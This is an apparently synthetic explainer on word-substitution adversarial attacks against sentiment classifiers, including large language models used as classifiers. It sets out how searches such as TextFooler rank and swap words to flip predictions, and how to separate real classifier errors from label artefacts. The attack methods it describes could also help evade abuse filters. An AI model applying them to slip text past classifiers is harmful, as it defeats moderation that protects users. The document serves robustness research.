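# False positives and false negatives in adversarial attacks on sentiment classifiers, and how to tell a real flip from a label artefact

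## Sentiment classifiers and word-substitution attacks

A sentiment classifier is a program that sorts texts by the opinion they express. The simplest and most studied kind is binary, labelling a review or comment as either negative or positive. Companies run these programs on product reviews and social media, and investors can use the results when deciding whether to buy or sell.

Since about 2018, researchers have tested these classifiers with word-substitution attacks, which automatically search for word replacements, usually supposed synonyms, that change a text's predicted label. The attacks often succeed, on some classifiers more than 90% of the time, and researchers usually count every success as a classifier error. This count is wrong if the altered text no longer deserves its original label or if that label was already incorrect, and both sometimes happen.

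### From text to probability

A classifier converts the words of a text into numbers and puts them through many layers of arithmetic to produce a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A logit can be positive or negative and means little by itself. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) attacks two-class models, which predict the class with the higher logit.

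A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Call the positive logit a and the negative logit b. The softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes both numbers positive, and then divides each by their sum, so that the two results add up to 1:

p(positive) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Divide the top and the bottom by e^a, and the two logits collapse into a single quantity, the gap g = a − b:

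p(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

Logits of 5 and 3 give the same probability as logits of 1 and −1, because the gap is 2 in both cases. A gap of 0.5 gives the positive label a probability of 62.2%, a gap of 2 gives 88.1%, and a gap of 4 gives 98.2%. Negative gaps swap the two labels' probabilities, so at g = −2 the positive label gets 11.9% and the negative label 88.1%.

At g = 0 each label has a probability of 50%. The classifier outputs "positive" when the probability of the positive label is above this threshold and "negative" when it is below. The confidence score is the probability of the winning label, so in a two-class model it cannot fall below 50%. An attack must push g across zero, but equal reductions in the gap do not lower confidence equally. Shrinking the gap from 4 to 2 lowers confidence by only ten points, while shrinking it from 2 to 0 lowers confidence by 38 points and brings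 the text to the edge of the other label.

### Training sets, test sets and four datasets

Developers train a modern classifier on a training set, a collection of texts that each carry a reference label. They adjust the model's internal weights until it gives high probability to those labels. They hold back a second labelled collection, the test set, to measure how well the model does on texts it wasn't trained on. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts on which the prediction matches the reference label, so a correct prediction counts as an error if the label is wrong.

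Four English datasets recur in this research. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, give the sizes and average lengths of the first three:

- **IMDB:** whole film reviews, 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing, averaging 215 words.
- **Yelp** (in full, Yelp Polarity): reviews of businesses, 560,000 for training and 38,000 for testing, averaging 152 words, with labels that come from the star ratings.
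- **MR:** single sentences from film reviews on the Rotten Tomatoes website, about 9,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, averaging 20 words. Some papers call this dataset Rotten Tomatoes.
- **SST-2:** the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which takes its sentences from the same Rotten Tomatoes collection as MR but has its own labels.

Jin and colleagues trained several classifiers on the first three datasets, including BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018 that other developers train further for particular tasks. BERT's clean accuracy was 85.8% on MR, 92.2% on IMDB and 96.1% on Yelp. The single sentences in MR are harder to classify, presumably because the verdict appears several times in a long review and may appear only once in a 20-word sentence.

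### What an attack does

*TextAttack* (2020), a software library that reimplements published attacks, breaks each attack into four parts. The goal is to change the prediction. With only two labels, aiming for any wrong label is the same as aiming for a particular one. The transformation is the swap, such as replacing a word with one of its eight nearest neighbours in a word embedding, a table that represents each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways are close together. The constraints limit what the attack may do, for example by capping the changes at 20% of the words. The search procedure picks which words to swap and in what order.

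*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical example. The original IMDB review contains the phrase "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", and the classifier labelled it negative with 78.0% confidence. The attack changed five words. The three uses of "terrible" became "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" became "regarded", and "kids" became "youngsters". The classifier then labelled the review positive with 59.8% confidence, though no competent reader would take the new version for praise. Inverting the formula gives g = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the classifier's probability for the positive label, so the gap went from about −1.27 to +0.40.

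*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes synonym substitution from attacks that misspell words, insert or remove words, or paraphrase the whole text. A misspelling produces a string that the classifier has no useful entry for, but the meaning usually survives because human readers mentally correct it. A paraphrase can rewrite the entire sentence. Word substitution falls between the two. It keeps the sentence's structure but replaces some words with other real words, so each swap could change the meaning.

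Most of these attacks treat the classifier as a black box, which means the attacker can submit texts and see the output but has no access to the weights. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, distinguish soft-label attacks, which use the confidence scores, from hard-label attacks, which use only the predicted label. Soft-label attacks are easier because the attacker can see from a small drop in confidence that a swap helped, even when the label has not changed. Guo and colleagues point out that most commercial services don't provide confidence scores, so the hard-label case is more realistic.

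### Why text is not like images

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The idea comes from research on image recognition, where an attacker can shift thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see. An altered photograph of a cat looks the same as the original, so the label still applies and nobody has to check it.

Alzantot and colleagues acknowledge that every word change in a text is visible and that replacing a single word can drastically alter a document's meaning. Morris and colleagues also note that an indistinguishable change to text is impossible, so they define an adversarial example as a changed text that flips the prediction while obeying stated linguistic constraints, such as keeping the meaning and the grammar.

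Two of the altered texts in their paper show that a changed prediction can be either a classifier error or a reasonable response to a changed meaning. In the first, "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" becomes a sentence beginning "Skip the films", and BERT's prediction goes from negative to positive. The classifier is wrong, because the sentence still advises skipping. In the second, a film's makers deliver "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" instead of "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", and the prediction goes from positive to negative. The new prediction seems reasonable for the altered text. An automatic evaluation counts both as successful attacks because it only compares the new prediction with the original reference label, so someone has to read the texts to tell the two cases apart.

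### The attack success rate

The standard score for an attack is the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked texts for which the attack finds a flip within its constraints. The rate normally covers only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way, and Alzantot and colleagues had already drawn their sample from correctly classified reviews so that the classifier's ordinary mistakes would not affect the result.

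Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, write the rate as a formula:

attack success rate = (original accuracy − accuracy under attack) / original accuracy

Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on a sample of 1,000 sentences from MR, and its accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. BERT therefore classified 860 sentences correctly before the attack and 115 after it, so the attack flipped 745, or 86.6% of the 860. Dividing by all 1,000 sentences would give 74.5%, so it is worth checking which denominator a paper uses. Dividing by the number classified correctly before the attack gives 85.0% for IMDB and 93.2% for Yelp.

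A success rate also depends heavily on the attack's constraints. Morris and colleagues kept the search procedure of Jin and colleagues but required closer synonyms, sentences more similar to the originals, and clean grammar. The success rate on BERT fell to 10.6% on MR, 13.9% on IMDB and 5.3% on Yelp. It fell because the stricter constraints left the attack fewer swaps to try on an equally vulnerable classifier. A 90% success rate thus reflects how fragile the classifier is, how good the search is, and how much damage to the text the researchers allowed.

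### A short history of the attacks

In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues published one of the first attacks based on synonym swaps. They attacked an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes text one word after another, which had 90% clean accuracy on IMDB. Their search used a genetic algorithm, which builds better altered texts from earlier ones. It flipped the classifier's prediction on 97% of 1,000 reviews while changing 14.7% of the words on average. When 20 volunteers labelled 100 altered reviews, 92.3% of their responses matched the original sentiment. *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on defences, still uses the attack as one of its three standard tests.

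TextFooler, the 2019 attack by Jin and colleagues, is simpler and much faster than the genetic attack. It ranks words by their influence on the prediction and replaces them one at a time. It showed that BERT, then the strongest model available for the job, was also vulnerable. TextFooler got higher success rates than the genetic attack because its constraints were looser, not because it searched better. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches on MR with TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search flipped 95.0% and TextFooler's own search 91.1%.

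In 2020 several groups began taking replacement words from masked language models such as BERT, which are trained to fill in blanks. Singh and colleagues list BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE among these attacks. Each hides a word and uses the model to predict what would fit the gap. The predicted words tend to suit their context better than synonyms from a table, but they need not mean the same as the original. "Great" and "dull" fit equally well after "the film was". Singh and colleagues' own 2026 attack uses context in a similar way, and their illustration of how it stores changes turns "green grapes" into "green apples". In its best case, the attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it to 27.6%. However, it also changed nearly twice as many words as BAE and placed no constraint on similarity of meaning, which gave it an advantage in the comparison.

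The most recent work turns to large language models. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a model, used as a classifier without further training, receives an instruction with the text and answers in words, which the developer's software then maps to a label. The model's output is therefore text instead of two logits. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the model may answer outside the list of permitted labels, giving "Happy" when the list offers "Joy", and assumes that the attacker gets no probabilities. Its attack trains a stand-in classifier and uses it to prepare the altered text. This reaches success rates of up to 50.81% with a single query per text, whereas TextFooler needed more than 1,100 queries for an average IMDB review.

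Liu and colleagues also prepare their altered texts on stand-in models, then allow ten tries on the real target. The table shows their Yelp results alongside the earlier ones and those of Belde and colleagues, who took synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and did not limit how many words the attack could change.

| Source | Classifier | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
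| Alzantot and colleagues | LSTM | IMDB | 90% | 97% |
| Jin and colleagues | BERT | IMDB | 90.9% | 85.0% |
| Belde and colleagues | DeBERTa | IMDB | 94% | 70% |
| Belde and colleagues | Llama 3 | IMDB | 92% | 98% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Yelp | 94.2% | 65.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Yelp | 93.6% | 72.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Yelp | 95.0% | 64.4% |

Rows from different papers can't be compared directly, because the constraints and the number of permitted queries differ. The results within Belde and colleagues' paper can be compared, and there the newer and larger model was not more robust. Llama 3's predictions flipped far more often on IMDB than those of DeBERTa, a refinement of BERT. Belde and colleagues admit that no human checked their replacements, so nobody knows how many of those flips were errors.

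Weaker attacks do fail on large models. Sultana and colleagues tested an earlier method in which a language model adds typos, swaps synonyms or paraphrases without guidance. It succeeded at most about 1% of the time on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, in tasks such as spam and hate-speech detection. Even papers from 2026 mostly study models several generations old, such as GPT-3.5, from 2022, and Llama 3, from 2024.

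## False positives, false negatives, real flips and label artefacts

A sentiment classifier produces a false positive when it labels a negative text positive, and a false negative when it labels a positive text negative. Both terms describe the classifier's answer to a single text, and both errors occur without any attack.

A flip is a change in the predicted label between the original and the altered text, and it may not be an error. Checking whether it is one requires the reader label, the sentiment that competent readers assign to the altered text without seeing the dataset's label or the model's prediction. If the prediction contradicts the reader label, the flip is real. If the evaluation counts the flip as an error only because the reference label is wrong for the altered text, the flip is a label artefact.

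A real flip from negative to positive produces a false positive, and one from positive to negative produces a false negative. A label artefact produces neither, because the classifier's new prediction is correct.

### Four published flips

The sentence beginning "Skip the films", from Morris and colleagues, is a false positive produced by a real flip. Their caption gives the direction as positive to negative, but the predictions printed beside the two sentences go from negative to positive. The printed direction must be the right one, because the attack starts from texts that the classifier labelled correctly and the original sentence is negative.

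*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks on sentiment and abuse classifiers, contains an artefact in the same direction. The classifier labelled the original SST-2 sentence, "the acting is amateurish", negative with 63.7% confidence. One attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", and the prediction became positive with 62.3% confidence. Asthana and colleagues note that the swap also changed the true label, so the new prediction is correct.

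Two other attacks on this sentence only misspelled "amateurish". The classifier labelled the sentence positive with 82.1% confidence when the word was "amateirish" and 91.2% when it was "aateurish". It was more confident in both mistakes than in its correct answer. Readers can still recognise the word, so both flips are real.

The flip in the review where a "riveting" ride became a "baffling" motorbike is a label artefact. Morris and colleagues list the swap as one that failed to preserve the meaning. "Baffling" and "sappy" are both complaints, so most readers would presumably call the altered sentence negative, as BERT did.

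The last example is harder to classify. "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction", and BERT's prediction went from positive to negative. Morris and colleagues list this as a change that might make a reader suspicious, not as a change of meaning. If readers still take it as clumsy praise, BERT has produced a false negative. But "gargantuan" means enormous, and it isn't obvious whether an enormous amount of character interaction is good or bad. In a long review, the other sentences would make this clear, but this example has only three words.

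| Change in prediction | Readers keep the original sentiment | Readers give the opposite sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to positive | "film" → "films": real flip, false positive | "amateurish" → "enthusiastic": label artefact |
| Positive to negative | "Great" → "Gargantuan": real flip and false negative, if readers still find praise | "riveting" → "baffling", "romantic" → "sappy": label artefact |

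### The rule for two labels

With only two labels, a judge can separate real flips from artefacts without looking at the prediction. Call the original text x, the altered text x′ and the reference label y. Let f(x) and f(x′) be the classifier's predictions, and let r be the reader label of x′. An evaluation counts a success when

f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y

*Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) studies attacks that replace one word. It uses the second condition in this form and also requires the altered text to be fluent and similar to the original.

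Only one label differs from y, so f(x′) must be that label. Readers who reject y and choose the opposite sentiment must choose it too. There are then two cases:

- If r = y, the prediction contradicts the readers, and the flip is real.
- If r ≠ y, then r = f(x′), so the prediction is right and the flip is an artefact.

The judge therefore has to answer only one question, which is whether the altered text still deserves its reference label.

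The rule works whatever made the label wrong. In the "enthusiastic" example, the label was right for the original sentence and the swap made it wrong. Now suppose the dataset had mislabelled a review from the start and the swap didn't change its sentiment. The classifier's first answer matched the wrong label, so the flip corrected a mistake, but the evaluation would record it as a classifier failure.

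*Adversarial Gain* (2018) examined single-word attacks on an SST-2 classifier. One attack, on a sentence about an actor's "best screen work", changed the prediction from positive with almost 100% probability to negative with 66%. The paper observes that the sentence's sentiment had also shifted, so the model was less likely to be making a mistake.

An attacker who may use any words can easily flip a sentiment classifier's prediction by changing the sentiment of the text. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) asked people to carry out the attacks. They flipped the prediction 86% of the time when they could swap words freely, and 49% of the time when they had to keep the sentiment and make the text sound natural. Some of that drop may come from the demand for natural wording, so it doesn't measure the share of label artefacts.

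### Texts with no clear label

The rule assumes that readers will choose one of the two labels, but sometimes they find the altered text neutral, mixed or unintelligible, or they disagree with each other. They have then rejected the reference label, but that doesn't make the opposite label right. A two-label classifier can't correctly label such a text, so the flip should be classed as indeterminate rather than as real or an artefact.

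Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, allow for this in their formal definitions. They imagine an ideal judge who assigns each input either to one of the classes or to a "garbage class" for inputs that nobody could label. Their experiments on images of handwritten digits needed a similar category. In one test they accepted a label only if at least 70% of the people who saw an altered digit agreed on it. They report 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 with no consensus. These counts add up to 107, but there were only 100 images, so at least one count is wrong. Even so, people evidently could not agree on a fair number of the images.

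Studies that ask only whether the label survived can hide the indeterminate cases. Asthana and colleagues had five workers rate each altered text from 1 to 5 and took the median. They counted a positive label as preserved if the median was above 3 and a negative label as preserved if it was below 3. A text with a median of exactly 3 therefore counted as not preserved, although a positive or negative prediction wasn't right for it either. They found that about 51% of the altered sentiment texts kept their label. It does not follow that the other 49% were artefacts. If k is the share of real flips, c the share of artefacts and u the share of indeterminate flips, then

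k + c + u = 1

and knowing k fixes only the sum of the other two.

With three labels, the shortcut fails for a different reason. One dataset in *TCAB* contains tweets about climate change and has neutral as a third label. Suppose a swap makes a negative tweet neutral and the classifier now labels it positive. Readers reject both the old label and the prediction, so the classifier is wrong, but the judge can find this out only by comparing the reader label with the prediction.

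### One success rate, two error rates

A single attack success rate combines flips in both directions, so it can hide that a classifier is much weaker on one class than the other. In an invented example, a dataset has 500 negative and 500 positive reviews, all correctly labelled, and a classifier gets 450 of each right. Its false-positive rate, the share of negative reviews it labels positive, is 50/500, or 10%. Its false-negative rate, the share of positive reviews it labels negative, is also 10%.

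If an attack flips 540 of the 900 reviews that the classifier got right, its success rate is 60%. The flips could divide evenly, with 270 from each class, or unevenly, with 405 of the 450 negative reviews flipping (90%) and only 135 of the 450 positive ones (30%). The success rate is 60% either way. A confusion matrix, which is a table that compares true labels with predictions, shows the difference. Each line below is one such matrix written as a row.

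| | Negative, labelled negative | Negative, labelled positive (false positives) | Positive, labelled positive | Positive, labelled negative (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 450 | 50 | 450 | 50 |
| Even attack, by reference label | 180 | 320 | 180 | 320 |
| Uneven attack, by reference label | 45 | 455 | 315 | 185 |
| Uneven attack, by reader label | 99 | 374 | 396 | 131 |

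The even attack raises both error rates to 64%. The uneven one raises the false-positive rate to 91% and the false-negative rate to only 37%. The difference would matter a great deal to a company that uses the classifier to find complaints, because every false positive is a complaint it misses.

The last row takes the readers' judgements into account. Suppose they decide that 81 of the 405 flips to positive are artefacts, because those reviews have become positive, and that 54 of the 135 flips to negative are artefacts too. Assume for simplicity that no flip is indeterminate and that every other review has kept its sentiment. The 81 reviews then move from the false positives to the true positives, and the 54 move from the false negatives to the true negatives. There are now 473 negative and 527 positive reviews, so the false-positive rate becomes 374/473, or 79%, and the false-negative rate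 becomes 131/527, or 25%. Only 405 of the 540 flips are real, so the success rate falls from 60% to 45%.

Published papers normally give one pooled rate, and a short search turned up no class-by-class rates for attacks on sentiment classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) ran several attacks on twenty widely used open models and found average success rates between 30% and 78%, but those averages don't show which class was weaker. Asthana and colleagues also pool the two sentiment classes, so TextFooler's 94% on SST-2, for example, covers flips in both directions.

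Their abuse data is the exception. They attacked only toxic comments there, reasoning that people are more likely to want abuse to get past a filter than to want harmless text blocked. TextFooler's 83% on Hatebase, one of the abuse datasets, therefore covers only the toxic-to-harmless direction. No single-direction rates seem to be available for sentiment, so the published rates don't show whether attacks produce more false positives or more false negatives.

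### Missed errors

An attack evaluation can also miss errors. Suppose a language model proposes replacing "great" with "dull", which makes the review negative, and the classifier still labels it positive. The classifier is wrong, but the attack is searching for a changed prediction, so it rejects the swap and tries another. If no swap changes the prediction, the evaluation counts the classifier as robust on that review despite this error.

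A real flip on a positive review produces a false negative, whereas a missed error produces a false positive, because the review has become negative but the classifier still labels it positive. To find missed errors, researchers have to ask readers to judge failed attacks as well as successful ones. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* does this and reports how often the sentiment stayed the same for each group.

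A more direct method is to change the sentiment on purpose and see whether the prediction changes too. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to ten datasets, including IMDB. A contrast set consists of a test example and one or more slightly edited versions, usually with a different correct label. Experts write the edits without consulting a model and update the label. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples almost the "methodological opposite", because those are supposed to change the prediction but not the correct label.

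Some of the edits are no bigger than a typical word-substitution attack. In one negative review, the writer was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick" by the end. The edit changed these phrases to "extremely amused" and "quite happy". Three people spent about 70 hours making and checking edits like this for 588 reviews, 488 of them from the test set.

BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original test reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones. It classified both versions correctly in 77.8% of the pairs, so in about 16% it was right before the edit and wrong after it. The edits changed the sentiment and there are only two labels, so BERT's prediction must have stayed the same in those pairs. About one in six of the reviews that BERT originally classified correctly therefore produced an error that an ordinary attack evaluation would have missed.

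To check whether the edits had made the reviews confusing, Gardner and colleagues labelled at least 100 pairs themselves, with different people doing the editing and the labelling. They scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edited reviews were hardly any harder for people to label.

The reviews came from an earlier paper, *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019). The researchers paid crowd workers to rewrite IMDB reviews so that the opposite label applied, and told them to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. The researchers read every rewrite and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam. Of the final 2,440 pairs, they used 1,707 for training, 245 for tuning the models and 488 for testing.

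They then trained several classifiers, first on the originals alone and then on both the originals and the rewrites. The table shows the accuracy of three of them. The SVM, or support vector machine, is a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, and the Bi-LSTM is an LSTM that processes the text in both directions.

| Classifier | Trained on originals: original / rewritten reviews | Trained on both: original / rewritten reviews |
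|---|---|---|
| SVM | 80.0% / 51.0% | 83.7% / 87.3% |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3% / 55.7% | 81.5% / 92.0% |
| BERT | 87.4% / 82.2% | 88.5% / 95.1% |

An accuracy of 51% is about what guessing would give. Kaushik and colleagues don't report how often a model got both versions of a review right, but we can use the two accuracies to work out how often it could have been right before the rewrite and wrong after it. For the SVM, this happened on at least 29% of the pairs (80 minus 51) and at most 49% (100 minus 51). For BERT, the range is 5% to 18%.

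The simpler models had learned to use words such as "romantic" and "horror", which go with good or bad reviews in the training set without expressing an opinion. Someone who turns a bad review into a good one has little reason to remove them. Training on both versions of each review removed this correlation because the same words then appeared under both labels. BERT reached 95.1% on the rewritten reviews after this training, but only 86.1% when trained on twice as many original reviews instead, so having more data doesn't explain all of the improvement.

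The 95.1% may be misleading because the crowd workers left traces of their editing. BERT could tell original reviews from rewritten ones 77.3% of the time, and a model trained on such rewrites may learn some of the workers' habits along with the sentiment.

All of these accuracies are for models from 2020 or earlier, but the two test sets have stayed in use. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), which tries looser rewrites as training data, evaluates sentiment models on both, and *PairCFR* (2024) trains on the same 2,440 pairs. The gap between the SVM and BERT suggests models with more pretraining handle such edits better, so a current large language model would probably make fewer of these errors. Gardner and colleagues warn that a good score on a contrast set would not prove that a model handles all such changes, because the set covers only a few of the possible edits.

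### Robust to changes that matter

Making a classifier more resistant to attacks can increase the number of missed errors. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the usual definition of robustness, which requires a model to give the same answer for every input within some distance of the original. If one of those inputs really belongs to another class, the robust model gets it wrong. Reducing the distance excludes such inputs, but it also excludes harmless changes that a good model should withstand.

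Avoiding both problems requires a measure of distance that always places inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different ones. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could classify a new input perfectly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example. The argument applies to any measure of similarity, including those that attacks on text use to screen their swaps.

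Their experiments on digits show how large the effect can be. One model was mathematically proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change below a certain size. The researchers made 100 altered images within that limit, aiming to turn one digit into another. The model's answers matched the original labels on 96% of these images, but matched the labels people gave the altered images on only 63%. On 50 images that a researcher altered by hand, the model agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it only guaranteed agreement with the original labels, even when the changes had made those labels wrong. An undefended network agreed with people more often than the robust models did.

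Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found the same trade-off in text. They call an altered text "fickle" if the prediction changes but the correct label doesn't, and "obstinate" if the correct label changes but the prediction doesn't. A fickle example is a real flip, and an obstinate one is an error that an evaluation may miss. In one example, BERT had to decide whether two questions were duplicates. The first asked about the difference between analogue and digital systems. After the attack changed "difference" to "sameness", BERT still classified the questions as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

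Chen and colleagues trained models with *SAFER* (2020), a method that aims to guarantee the same correct prediction for every permitted synonym swap. They then attacked the models with synonyms, which should not change the label, and with antonyms, which should. An antonym attack succeeds when the prediction stays the same. On natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the training cut the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT from 36% to 11% but raised that of antonym attacks from 56% to 63%. On the duplicate questions, synonym attacks fell from 21% to 5% and antonym attacks rose from 45% to 50%.

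The trade-off doesn't appear everywhere. Another robust training method, A2T, reduced both kinds of error for BERT on the duplicate questions. When the researchers added or removed a "not" instead of using antonyms, they found the trade-off on the duplicate questions but no significant one on natural language inference. They also developed a training method that pulls a text's internal representation towards that of its synonym version and away from that of its antonym version. On natural language inference, one form of this method lowered the success rate of antonym attacks on BERT from 57% to 34% and of synonym attacks from 37% to 26%. It did much better than *SAFER* against antonym attacks but worse against synonym attacks.

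None of these experiments used a sentiment task. Chen and colleagues chose tasks with pairs of sentences because a single antonym is likely to break the relation between them, but even for these tasks they assumed the labels had changed and didn't ask readers to check. The same problem would arise in sentiment classification whenever developers train a model on altered reviews that keep their old labels, because every artefact becomes a mislabelled training example. That may be why Morris and colleagues found that training on TextFooler's altered texts lowered a model's accuracy, while training on texts from their stricter version of the attack did not.

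## Why swapping words changes the prediction

The same search produces both real flips and label artefacts because an attack chooses its swaps mainly by the classifier's output. A swap can lower the score either by causing a classifier error or by turning praise into complaint.

### The greedy search

Most word-substitution attacks search greedily. At each step they take the swap that looks best, and they never go back to reconsider it. TextFooler, as Jin and colleagues describe it, works like this:

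1. Delete each word in turn, submit the shortened text, and record how far the probability of the current label falls. Rank the words by this fall, leaving out function words such as "the" and "when".
2. Take the top word and look up its 50 nearest neighbours in a word embedding designed for finding synonyms. Discard any that are a different part of speech, and any that change the sentence too much according to an automatic similarity score.
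3. Submit one version of the text for each remaining candidate. If none flips the prediction, keep the one that lowers the probability of the current label most and move on to the next word in the ranking. If none lowers it, leave the word alone.
4. Stop as soon as a candidate flips the prediction. If several do, keep the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original. If the words run out first, the attack has failed.

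The ranking uses a simple subtraction. For a text x with label y, the importance of a word w is

importance(w) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without w)

TextFooler scores a word's importance by how much the original label's probability falls when the word is deleted. If the deletion flips the prediction, TextFooler adds the rise in the other label's probability. With two labels, the rise equals the fall, so the score doubles.

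The attack chooses each swap to lower the score as much as possible, but once it can flip the label, it chooses the swap that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran four attacks on BERT: TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and PWWS, a 2019 attack that takes its candidates from WordNet. They point out that all except PWWS choose the last swap for similarity, which tends to make it milder than the earlier ones. PWWS chooses by score throughout.

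### A worked example

Suppose a very simple classifier gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up to get the gap g between the positive and negative logits. It has to label this review:

"We saved this romance for date night. Dull title, charming film."

The weights are −1.5 for "dull", +0.6 for "saved", +1.4 for "charming" and zero for everything else, so the gap is +0.5 and the classifier labels the review positive with a probability of 0.62. The weight for "saved" is a mistake. The classifier might have learned it from phrases like "saved by a great cast", but here the word only means that the couple waited to see the film.

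| Version of the review | Gap | p(positive) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.5 | 0.62 |
| "charming" deleted | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| "saved" deleted | −0.1 | 0.48 |
| "dull" deleted | +2.0 | 0.88 |
| "charming" → "winsome" | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| "charming" → "creepy" | −1.9 | 0.13 |

Deleting "charming" lowers the probability most, so the attack replaces that word first. Suppose the candidate replacements are "winsome" and "creepy". "Winsome" means much the same as "charming", but it was rare in the training data and the classifier gives it a weight of only +0.2. The review still praises the film, but the classifier now labels it negative, so this is a real flip and a false negative. "Creepy" has a weight of −1.0 and also flips the prediction to negative. Few people would use it to recommend a romance for date night, so readers would call the new review negative too, which makes this flip a label artefact.

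"Winsome" lowers the probability by 29 points and "creepy" by 49, so an attack that ranks candidates by the fall in the score selects "creepy", the artefact. Replacing a word of weight w with one of weight v changes the gap by v − w, so the largest fall always comes from the candidate with the lowest weight. In any classifier that has learned something about sentiment, the lowest weights mostly belong to words that readers also find negative. A better classifier makes this problem worse, because its lowest weights belong more reliably to negative words.

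TextFooler would probably avoid the artefact here. Both candidates flip the prediction, so it would choose the more similar sentence, presumably the one with "winsome". PWWS would choose "creepy" if WordNet listed both. But TextFooler's rule helps only with the last swap. If the review had two more words of praise, worth +1.2 and +1.0, the gap would be +2.7. "Winsome" would then lower it to +1.5 and "creepy" to +0.3, and neither would flip the prediction. TextFooler would keep "creepy", because it lowers the score more, and go on to the next word. Only the filtering of candidates before the classifier scores them could still prevent the artefact.

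### How much depends on one word

The classifier in the example goes wrong partly because its prediction depends so heavily on one word. Replacing "charming" with any word whose weight is below +0.9 flips the prediction, and nearly all words have weights below that.

Changing a single word can also flip BERT's prediction, even though BERT is far more complicated than a sum of weights. *Single Word Change is All You Need* reports that, on the MR dataset, 49% of TextFooler's successful attacks on BERT changed only one word, as did 67% of BAE's and 66% of CLARE's. Longer texts usually need more changes. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on Yelp reviews of under 80 words, 26% of its successes differed from the original by one or two words.

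The MIT group then measured how easily each word in BERT's vocabulary could change a prediction. They call the measure single-word flip capability and write it as κ, the Greek letter kappa. To compute it for a word w, take every training sentence that the classifier labels correctly and put w in place of each word of the sentence in turn. The sentence counts if at least one of these versions changes the prediction:

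κ(w) = sentences that w can flip / sentences classified correctly

Computing this by brute force for about 30,000 words took 115 hours on a graphics processor for MR alone. Of these words, 95% could each flip at least 12.4% of the MR sentences. The most effective 0.1%, about 30 words, could flip as many as 49.4%.

κ counts flips without checking whether the new word is a synonym or the sentence is still grammatical. MR sentences average 32 words by the group's own count, so each word can be tried in about 32 positions per sentence, and a flip in any one of them is enough. One of those positions usually holds the word that expresses the opinion. If replacing "charming" with "winsome" changes the prediction, the flip is real. If the replacement is "dreadful", the flip is an artefact. If it is "table", the sentence has no clear opinion and the flip is indeterminate. κ counts all three the same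 way, so the 12.4% is not an error rate. For any given word, it can give at most an upper limit on how many sentences that word flips wrongly.

The group's own attack, SP-Attack, partly accounts for meaning. It tries only the 50 words with the highest κ, at every position, and then filters the results for similarity and fluency. It succeeded on 93.5% of MR sentences with a single change. Human checkers thought that most of the altered sentences they saw kept their label, which is better evidence of real flips than κ is.

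The same group also trained BERT on sentences with one word replaced, sometimes at random, while keeping the old labels. They measured robustness as the share of sentence-word pairs in which substituting the word at any position can't flip the prediction. Estimated robustness rose from 86.4% to 99.8% on MR training sentences and from 77.2% to 83.1% on test sentences. SP-Attack's success rate fell from 93.5% to 61.8%, and accuracy on unaltered sentences barely changed. But a correct classifier must change its prediction when "dreadful" replaces the only word of praise, so some of the improvement on training sentences must be errors that this measure counts as robustness.

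### How often attacks replace opinion words

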